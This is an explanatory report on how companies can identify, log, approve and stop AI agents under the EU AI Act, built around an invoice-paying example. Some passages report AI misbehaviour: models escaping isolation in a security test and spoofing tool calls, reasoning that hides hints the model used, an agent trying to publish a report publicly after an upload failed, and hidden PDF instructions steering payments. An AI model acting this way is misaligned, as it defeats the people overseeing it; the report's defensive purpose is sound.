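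NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The listing also mentions a planned demonstration project, but the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), describes a demonstration as one possible outcome. In October NIST published a second blog post on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). A furniture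 maker that wants verifiable agents now will have to use whatever its bank and its software supplier support, and should ask both whether it could later move its identifiers to another system.

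## Recording what an agent does

A signed credential identifies the agent that asked the bank for a payment, but an investigator can use it only if somebody kept the request. The AI Act will require such records for the recruitment agent from December 2027, but not for the invoice agent.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

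activemind.legal's *Article 19* covers how long providers must keep logs, and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* covers how long deployers must. Providers and deployers must both keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

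Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If the recruitment agent's logs are on the accounting-software company's servers and the furniture maker cannot download them, the software company must keep them and the furniture maker probably does not have to. The developer of the language model receives every application as part of a request, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so neither article covers its records.

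Six months may also be too short. A rejected applicant might learn only in the eighth month that the agent had misread her CV. By then, both companies could have deleted the log. Her lawyer could argue that "appropriate to the intended purpose" required them to keep it longer, but the phrase doesn't specify how long.

The biggest gap is that the Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. For a recruitment agent, the Act does not mention tool calls, instructions or approvals. A provider that recorded only the agent's start and stop times would struggle to argue that the log could reveal a risk, but the Act has no list of required fields to show that the log is inadequate.

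### Unfinished standards

The European standards body CEN is drafting a logging standard, prEN 18229-1, to fill this gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that a working draft from January 2026 also covered transparency and human oversight. The version in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which went out for comment on 28 May, covers only logging. CEN expects to publish the standard at the end of May 2027, six months before the recruitment agent's duties begin.

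The draft defines an event broadly, including an expected change that does not happen, so a bank confirmation that never arrives could be an event worth logging. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take much longer than six months. But the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a provider could leave out events that threaten only a customer's money.

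An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies much of the technical detail. In the draft reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry may contain a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a level of severity. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and justifies the choice in its technical documentation. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, points out that the draft imposes no fixed format. It summarises the required information as largely error codes, failed operations and retries. These records would help an engineer after a crash, but they could miss a payment to a fraudster's account, which can go through without any error.

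Neither the European nor the international standard was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international one had reached its last draft stage. Only the European standard could later carry a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a faster procedure for six of their most delayed AI drafts. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that is well received at the comment stage skips the formal vote, and the comments are addressed in the next version. If the logging draft is one of the six, a valid objection that it suits agents badly might lead to changes only in the second edition.

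China and Singapore don't prescribe a format for an agent's log either. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The first version relied mainly on digital certificates for public AI services and labels on their output for traceability, which would help trace a text but not a payment. China's binding Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the EU. Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to decide what they want from monitoring before they choose what to log, and to prioritise risky actions such as payments and database changes. This advice is voluntary, but it is the most useful of the three for the invoice agent.

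### The log of one payment

Suppose the timber merchant sends invoice 1204 on 3 December for eighty oak boards at 80 euros each, or 6,400 euros. The sum is above 5,000 euros, so a clerk must approve it. Leaving out the price search and the ledger entry, a useful log of the payment might look like this:

| No. | Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Instruction | Task 8841 starts when an email arrives; standing instructions, version 12 |
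| 2 | 09:14:05 | Data read | The email, and the text extracted from its PDF |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Tool call | Search the ledger for order 562 |
| 4 | 09:14:10 | Result | Eighty oak boards at 80 euros each |
| 5 | 09:14:33 | Tool call | Pay 6,400 euros for invoice 1204 to the account ending 2207 |
| 6 | 09:14:33 | Permission applied | Payments above 5,000 euros need approval; payment held |
| 7 | 10:02:10 | Approval | Clerk 07 approves after seeing the invoice, the order and the account number |
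| 8 | 10:02:12 | Request sent | The payment tool sends the request to the bank, labelled with the invoice number |
| 9 | 10:02:14 | Result | The bank confirms the payment, reference 55310 |

Every entry would also contain the task number, the agent identifier, the model's name and version, and the version of the permission policy. The version numbers have the strongest basis in Article 12, because without them nobody could tell whether the agent had changed substantially since its assessment.

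*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a comparable log for agents that write software. It has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that answered, which would reveal whether a supplier had switched models without saying so. It also records a tool call and its result as two events with a shared identifier. If the bank connection dropped at 10:02:13, the invoice agent's log would contain entry 8, the call, without entry 9, the result, and the furniture maker would know to ask the bank before letting the agent try again. If the software wrote only one entry after each completed payment, the log would not show the attempt. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software, and they describe their design without reporting results from its use.

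Entry 2 contains the extracted text because a stored image of the invoice would not show any instructions hidden in the PDF.

A single "user" field would also not be enough. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. They describe each tool call by seven items: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its parameters, the authority delegated for it, the time and session, and the origin of the content that prompted it. Most business software already records the operation and its target. It rarely needs to record the origin of the content, because ordinary software doesn't follow instructions written in the documents it processes, such as invoices.

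Each missing field would leave a different question open:

| Missing field | What an investigator could not establish from the log |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Whether the agent exceeded its task or carried out a bad one |
| Data read | Whether hidden text in the PDF prompted the payment |
| Parameters | Which account the agent asked the bank to pay |
| Permission applied | Whether the payment tool checked the limit at all |
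| Approver | Whether a person agreed to the payment, and who |
| Result | Whether the money left, and so whether a second attempt is safe |
| Model version | Whether this was the model that the company had tested |
| Policy version | Whether the limit that morning was 5,000 euros or 50,000 |

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. The bank can supply the account and the result, and the merchant still has the original email. But no outsider can reconstruct the text the model received, the policy in force at 09:14 or what the clerk saw on the screen. A company that cannot log everything should log those three first.

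### Hash chains

An employee who had diverted a payment through the agent would want to change the account number in entry 5 afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, written H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry *e* together with the fingerprint before it:

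h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

The fingerprint h_5 therefore depends on entries 1 to 5, and h_9 depends on all nine. If the employee changes the account number in entry 5, the stored fingerprints h_5 to h_9 no longer match the entries.

But an employee who can rewrite the entries can usually rewrite the fingerprints too, so that the chain looks intact. A computer can recalculate five of them almost instantly. To detect this, the company has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere the employee can't reach, for instance to its outside accountant every evening. The accountant can later recompute the chain from the log and compare the results with the stored copies. If Tuesday's fingerprint matches and Wednesday's does not, somebody changed an entry made between the two.

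The employee could still change an entry before the evening copy goes out. Sending a fingerprint after every payment would leave only seconds to do so. With the common function SHA-256, each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so 200 payments a day would need only 6,400 bytes. The accountant also never sees the invoices, since nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the entries.

A hash chain protects only what was written into it. If the payment tool recorded "paid" when the bank had refused, the chain would preserve the false entry, and if the tool never recorded certain payments, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. Digital signatures have the same limit. Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature does not establish that the record is true or complete. Neither method stops anyone from deleting the whole log, although a copy of the fingerprint kept elsewhere would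 prove that a log had existed.

To help prevent false and missing entries, the software around the model should write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it. Kainan and Hershman describe an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models in an internal security test escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. These agents were working on hacking tasks, so the figure does not estimate what an accounting agent would do, but it is a good reason not to treat an agent's own transcript as the log.

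The furniture maker can also compare the log with a record that someone else controls, such as the bank statement. Every payment on the statement should have a matching log entry, and every entry marked "paid" should appear on the statement. This check would catch a payment that was never logged, which the hash chain could not detect.

### Logs as evidence

A log can be complete by the standards of Article 12 and free of tampering, yet still not be enough to settle a dispute. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues this for yes-or-no questions about particular events. Janssen defines a record as answering such a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, always returns the correct answer. No such procedure can exist if two histories with different answers to the question would leave the same record.

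Suppose the furniture maker has one agent that reads suppliers' confidential price lists and another that sends quotes to customers. The timber merchant suspects that a quote to a competitor revealed its secret discount. The log shows that one agent opened the price list at 11:02 and the other sent the quote at 11:05, and that both had permission. But the second agent could have taken the figure from a public website instead. The log would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether the secret leaked.

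Janssen argues that the record must also classify events in legally relevant terms and show how they relate. In this case, it would mark the price list as confidential and the customer as an outsider, and show which source the figure in the quote came from. An investigator needs the classification to know that the figure was secret, and the relation to know whether the secret reached the customer.

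The same reasoning applies to authority and human oversight. A log may show that the payment agent used a pass at 10:02 but not whether somebody had revoked it at 10:00. It may also show that nobody stopped a payment but not whether anybody could have, which depends on who had the power to intervene and how many seconds they had. Janssen therefore relies more on Article 14, which covers human oversight, than on Article 12, and accepts that the Act does not prescribe a particular structure for logs.

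The argument is sound but close to a truism, since no one can use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out. Janssen concedes that the argument would be trivial if companies' logs already contained these details, and has designed an experiment to find out how much the details matter. Three panels of experts would try to decide the same cases. One would use a plain log, one a log that also shows where information came from, and one a log with both additions. No results are available yet.

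The definition also sets a higher standard than civil courts, which don't need a procedure that is always right and rarely rely on one record. If no public website had ever shown the discounted price, a judge could reasonably infer that the figure came from the confidential list. A plain log may therefore still be useful as evidence. Adding more entries of the same kind won't help show where a figure came from, but labeling confidential files might.

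Missing logs can also hurt the company that should have kept them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product is defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals mention the lack of a legally required logging function as one such breach. But the directive compensates private individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the timber merchant with an unpaid bill.

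### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kainan and Hershman include it in their log. This reasoning is tempting to treat as evidence because it looks like an account of the decision written at the time. The reasoning for paying invoice 1204 might read, "The order matches and the price is normal, so I will pay."

This may not be why the model requested the payment. It generates the explanation and then the tool call as text, and the call need not follow from the explanation. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. That model is now several generations old, and test questions are unlike invoices, but the finding shows that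 a fluent explanation can omit something that influenced the answer. Some developers also provide only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit more.

An agent's written reasoning still helps investigators decide where to look. If the agent wrote that a clerk had verified the merchant's new account, an investigator can search for the matching approval. If there is none, the investigator can check whether the claim came from text the agent read or from a false note in its memory. The log should label the reasoning as model output and keep it separate from entries generated by the payment tool or the bank, so that nobody later mistakes the agent's claims for records of what happened.

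### Personal data and trade secrets

The fields that help an investigator most are also the most intrusive. At 200 invoices a day, six months of logs would contain the text of about 26,000 invoices, many with the names and bank details of sole traders. The log also records that clerk 07 took almost 48 minutes to approve a payment, so a manager could use it to monitor the clerk. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to delete the data when that purpose ends.

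These principles allow logging, but they make it hard to justify keeping everything just in case. The furniture maker could delete the agent's written reasoning after thirty days and the text it read after six months, but keep the tool calls, permissions and approvals for as long as it must keep the invoice for tax purposes. It could also replace the clerk's name with a number and let only Ines Moreau, the head of accounts, look up the name. VDE's summary of the international draft similarly says that companies should log user IDs where privacy permits and store long term only the logs that regulation or other law requires.

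Deletion conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a document from an entry changes the fingerprint of that entry and of every later one. The usual solution is to keep the document outside the chain and put only its fingerprint in the entry:

d = H(r, document)

Here *r* is a long random number, which the company stores with the document. After six months it deletes both, and the chain still matches because *d* has not changed. Without *r*, somebody could guess a short piece of data such as a bank account number, compute its fingerprint and check whether the guess was right. After deletion, however, nobody can use *d* to confirm a copy of the invoice that the merchant produces in court. The company could keep *r* for longer to allow this, but the fingerprint might then still count as personal data.

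Trade secrets create a different conflict. The log of invoice 1204 contains the merchant's prices, which the merchant would not want a rival's lawyer to read. It may also contain the software company's standing instructions, which took work to write and might help an attacker. The software company has a reasonable case for keeping those instructions from its customers, but a much weaker one for withholding the parameters of a payment made with the customer's own money. A contract can give the furniture maker its tool calls, permissions and results directly, and have an independent expert, bound by confidentiality, examine the instructions if a dispute arises.

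### Records in several organisations

Even a good log of the invoice agent covers only part of what happened. The model developer may have the model's input and output text, though perhaps only for a few weeks. The software company has the tool calls and the policy, the furniture maker knows whether the boards arrived, and the bank knows where the money went. If the merchant's invoice came from an agent, the reason for an inflated price may be in a log that the furniture maker has no right to see.

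A company that runs every agent in a process can use one log format and one set of retention periods for all of them. A platform shared by several organisations can require its members to keep compatible logs. When the agents belong to strangers on the open internet, how logs are kept and shared depends on contracts, goodwill or a court order.

A shared task number makes separate records much easier to combine. The agent would send the same number, such as 8841, with every request, and each organisation would store it with its own entry. Without it, an investigator would have to match records by time and amount. That works for a payment of 6,400 euros but not for twenty identical requests to a model.

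The clocks must agree as well. The clerk approved the payment at 10:02:10, and the payment tool sent the request two seconds later. If the bank's clock were three seconds slow, the bank would record the payment at 10:02:09, apparently before anyone had approved it. Under CEN's copy of the international draft, timestamps should be as accurate as the type of event requires, and entries should be in the same order as the events where feasible. A provider can arrange this within its own system but not at the bank. The simplest safeguard is to include the approval's number in the payment request, so that the order of events can be established without comparing clocks.

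The furniture maker should agree on access to the records before it needs them. Its contract with the software company could guarantee a daily export of the agent's log, a minimum retention period and a warning before any deletion. If the software company refuses, the furniture maker can still keep its own copy of every incoming email, approval and bank statement. Those copies would show what the agent paid and who approved it, though probably not why the agent asked to make the payment.

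## Human approval and intervention

The log of invoice 1204 shows that clerk 07 approved a payment of 6,400 euros, but not whether the clerk read the invoice first. The approval protects the furniture maker only if the clerk could have recognised a bad payment and would have refused it. The AI Act's rules on human oversight, like its rules on logs, will apply to the recruitment agent from December 2027 but not to the invoice agent.

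### What providers must build

*Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the recruitment agent, these might work as follows:

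- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. The owner of the furniture company would know that the agent often misreads two-column CVs.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The software might show the owner some applications before it shows their scores.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might measure how closely a CV matches the job description, which is different from the chance that the applicant would be a good joiner.
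- Disregard, override or reverse the output. The owner could put a low-scoring applicant back on the shortlist.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The owner could stop the screening before the agent emails any rejections.

For systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14(5) generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not otherwise require a person to approve an output in advance. A provider could probably comply by designing the agent to act first, as long as a person can then reverse the result.

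### What deployers must do

Article 26(2) of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk copy) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The paragraph doesn't define these terms in practical detail. For the recruitment agent, competence presumably includes knowing enough about joinery to judge an application, and support should include enough time to read it. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how to comply or who the person should be. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

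Gardhouse and colleagues see a larger gap because, in their reading, deployers don't have to implement the oversight measures that providers must design and explain to them. They argue that the general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. The duty to monitor the system, in Article 26(5), requires only passive observation and suspension if a risk appears. That leaves appointing competent people as deployers' only explicit oversight duty.

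The text supports a stricter reading. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, which must cover human oversight. Article 26(3), as reprinted in rgpd.com's *Article 26*, preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase makes little sense unless deployers are expected to implement those measures. If the instructions required a trained person to read every application before the agent rejected it, a furniture maker that skipped this step would very likely breach Article 26(1).

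Gardhouse and colleagues argue more convincingly that much depends on the provider. If the provider's instructions are only to "ensure suitable human oversight", the deployer's duty is just as vague. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep instructions undemanding, since a recruitment tool that requires two hours of reading a day is harder to sell. Article 14 limits how little they can require, but a regulator would have to show that the specified measures were too weak for effective oversight.

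Formal authority can also be hard to use in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, so they formally had the authority that Article 26(2) requires. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

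### Choosing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a task where the agent must stop until a person approves. IMDA recommends checkpoints for four kinds of action:

| Reason for a checkpoint | IMDA's example | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | An action that may create legal liability | Accepting a supplier's new payment terms |
| Irreversible | Making a payment or sending a message | Paying more than 5,000 euros |
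| Unusual | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Paying a familiar supplier at an unfamiliar account |
| Defined by the user | Buying something above a price the user has set | Paying any bill from a merchant that has overcharged before |

A company that applied the second row literally would have a clerk approve every payment and every email. The furniture maker has instead decided that it can afford to lose up to 5,000 euros on a mistake. That limit is a business judgement, so it can't be set in a general list. The third row covers some of the remaining risk, such as the fraudster's invoice for 4,800 euros, which is below the limit and copies a genuine order but has a new account number.

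The payment tool also has to apply the limit to the whole invoice. If it checked each payment separately, the agent could pay the 6,400-euro invoice in two instalments of 3,200 euros without asking anyone. The agent could do this without intending to evade the rule, because agents often try another method when one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public website.

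CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, shows how a company can turn such categories into settings. According to IMDA's case study, its default permissions depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, valid for one session |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Approval, which can be permanent for a project or command |
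| Send a request over the network | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra check when someone first connects a new tool server |

Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. If an engineer has permanently approved a command for fetching documentation, and the agent later adds a second instruction that writes a file, the software can prompt for approval again.

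The permanent approval for shell commands is the least convincing default. A shell command can edit or delete files, so it is odd that approval to run one may be permanent when approval to edit a file expires at the end of the session. The renewed check for suspicious commands reduces the risk, but only for commands it recognises as suspicious. IMDA gives no figures on how often engineers reject a request or how often the check misses a suspicious command, so the case is better evidence that the design is workable than that its results are safe.

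### What an approval request should show

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, make the risk clear, and add information such as a confidence score where it helps. For invoice 1204, the clerk might see that the agent has proposed paying 6,400 euros to the timber merchant's account ending 2207, and that the payment needs approval because it exceeds 5,000 euros. The request could also show that the quantity and price match order 562, that the company has paid this account before, and that nobody can cancel the payment once the bank accepts it.

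The payment tool should fill in the approval request using the ledger and the list of approved suppliers. If the agent wrote the request itself, hidden text in a PDF could lead it to describe a new account as verified. An approval should cover only the payment shown on the screen, so that the agent cannot get approval for one account and then pay another.

An action may look harmless to an approver who can't see the steps before it. *Article 14 at runtime*, a Futurium forum post whose author promotes a monitoring tool, gives the example of an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it. Someone who approved each step separately might not notice that the agent was removing the company's records. Each approval request should therefore include a line or two about what the agent has just done.

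Editing an agent's proposed plan is sometimes better than approving or rejecting it, and IMDA suggests giving reviewers that option. For high-risk actions, it also suggests requiring a written reason for the decision. This requirement would slow down a reviewer who clicks through requests automatically, but after fifty requests many reviewers would paste in the same sentence.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default if nobody answers the approval request, or if the agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. For the invoice agent, this means holding the payment. That can still harm the merchant, who may need the money. The software could pass the request to Ines Moreau, the head of accounts, after four hours, and to a director the day before the bill is due.

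Denying unanswered requests by default is a poor choice where inaction is dangerous. If an agent controls the ventilation in the furniture maker's paint shop and asks for permission to turn it up, the software should not wait for a manager to reply. The company would have to decide beforehand which action is safe to take if no one answers.

### Whether people read what they approve

Much of the field data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts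 working until it stops.

Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily mean that the user caught a dangerous action. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more help. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, a kind of test that a clerk checking an invoice does not have.

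The same study examined almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. This is an upper bound, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a human. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to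 what they approve.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. This suggests that people engage more with one substantial proposal than with a stream of small requests. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which gives a more direct answer. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI classifier that can block actions. Its published figures are enough to reconstruct the full result:

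| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the automated check alone.

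Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

A clerk would probably do better than the testers, who were working on somebody else's code in a test environment where their mistakes had no consequences for them. A clerk knows the suppliers and may have to explain a missing 6,400 euros. But even if a clerk caught four times the share of dangerous requests that the testers did, almost half would still get through. Anthropic sells the automated check and published the results when it made the check the default. The experiment also did not measure how often the check blocked safe commands.

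Data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

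Automation bias also affects experts in other fields. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with simple explanations. An approval request that gives a fluent reason for a payment may likewise make the clerk less careful.

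An attentive reviewer can also fail to protect the person affected. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first.

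### The load on reviewers

If the furniture maker wanted a person to approve every change, the clerk would have to check each ledger entry and each payment. With 200 invoices a day, that makes 400 approvals. At 30 seconds each, they would take:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

Asking only about the riskiest 5% would leave 20 approvals, which take ten minutes. The other 380 actions would go ahead unseen.

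The better choice depends on two factors:

share of bad actions stopped = share that reach the reviewer × share that the reviewer recognises

A clerk who checks every request sees all the bad actions, but may be too tired to recognise many of them. At the testers' rate, the clerk would stop 13.6%. With only 20 requests, the clerk could spend five minutes on each, telephone a supplier if necessary, and still finish in half the time. If the clerk then recognised half of the bad actions on this shorter list, they would stop more than by checking everything, provided the list included at least 28% of all the bad actions (0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14%).

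Selecting requests by amount alone might not reach 28%, because a fraudster who knows the limit will stay below it. Selecting a random 5% would stop only about 2.5%. The company should therefore put more effort into choosing the 20 requests than into urging the clerk to concentrate. New account numbers, unusual prices and first payments to a supplier are better signs of fraud than a large amount.

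The right number of checkpoints also varies between agents. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. At that rate, about three of the invoice agent's 400 daily actions would be irreversible. But 200 of them are payments, so requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would still take 1 hour 40 minutes a day.

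The clerk can review a sample of the unseen actions afterwards. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, the clerk would review 38 of the 380 actions, which would take 19 minutes. If a recurring fault affected ten of the 380, a random sample of 38 would include at least one of them about two times in three. It would include a single fraudulent payment only one time in ten, and the clerk would see it only after the money had gone. Sampling is therefore useful for finding patterns but can't replace a checkpoint.

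Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might seem. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they may catch fewer, because each may rely on the other. Where independence matters, the EDPS suggests that each reviewer decide without seeing the other's answer. This is a reasonable precaution for a very large payment, but it would double the reviewing work for routine ones.

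### Measuring the quality of oversight

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve actions without reading them. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. How worrying that figure is depends on how often VioGén was wrong.

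The same ambiguity affects the invoice agent. Leaving aside good requests that the clerk rejects by mistake:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors the clerk catches

Two companies can have the same override rate even when one has a good agent and a careful clerk and the other lets many bad requests through. Suppose 1% of the agent's requests at the first company are wrong and the clerk catches every error, so the clerk rejects 1% of requests. If 10% are wrong at the second company and the clerk catches only a tenth of them, that clerk also rejects 1%, but nine bad requests in every hundred get through.

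A high override rate suggests a problem with the agent. The EDPS says an organisation should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. A sudden change in the rate may be more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% in a month without any update to the agent, the clerk has probably become less careful, or the suppliers' invoices have become simpler.

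Response times have similar problems. IMDA notes that very short ones may indicate fatigue or automation bias. A clerk who approves a payment in two seconds cannot have compared an invoice with an order. A long response time is weak evidence of careful review, because the clerk may have been doing something else. Clerk 07 took almost 48 minutes to approve invoice 1204 but may have been at lunch for most of that time. The software should start timing when the clerk opens the request, and the company should compare times for similar requests, because a familiar monthly bill takes less time than a new supplier's first invoice.

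Planting test cases gives a more direct measure. Airport security software already inserts fake weapons into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they spotted them. The furniture maker could send the clerk an invoice with the wrong account number and have the payment tool block the payment whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 such cases, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The tests also have to resemble real fraud, because obvious fakes would inflate the clerk's detection rate.

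All of these measures can distort the work if managers use them to judge individuals. A clerk with a target for overrides can meet it by rejecting good invoices, and a clerk who must spend 20 seconds on every request can wait out the time without reviewing it. Companies should also record the reasons for overrides and check later whether the overrides were right, because a person can replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

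The EDPS checklist also covers reviewers' working conditions. It suggests limiting each person's workload, giving reviewers no other tasks while they review, rotating them between tasks, and testing how well they decide without the system's help. These measures don't suit a furniture maker with two people in accounts well, since the clerk who approves payments also answers the telephone. Such a company would do better to reduce the number of approval requests.

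### Stopping an agent

A stop button has to leave the system in a safe state, which can be harder than switching it off. Suppose someone halts the invoice agent after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent records it. The ledger still shows the bill as unpaid, so a clerk may pay it again. A better design would block new payments, finish recording those the bank had already accepted, and give Ines Moreau a list of unfinished tasks.

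Stopping an agent must also stop everything it has started. If the invoice agent has given a second agent a ten-minute pass to make a payment, stopping the first agent does not cancel the pass. The payment tool should check for a stop order before every payment and reject all passes issued under the stopped agent's authority. Like the spending limit, this check works whether or not the model follows the stop order.

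Even a reliable stop button helps only if someone presses it in time. At 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, the agent handles one every 2.4 minutes. If the clerk takes half an hour to notice a fault, the agent will have handled about 12 more invoices by then. If the agent processed all 200 in five minutes, it would finish before the clerk noticed the fault.

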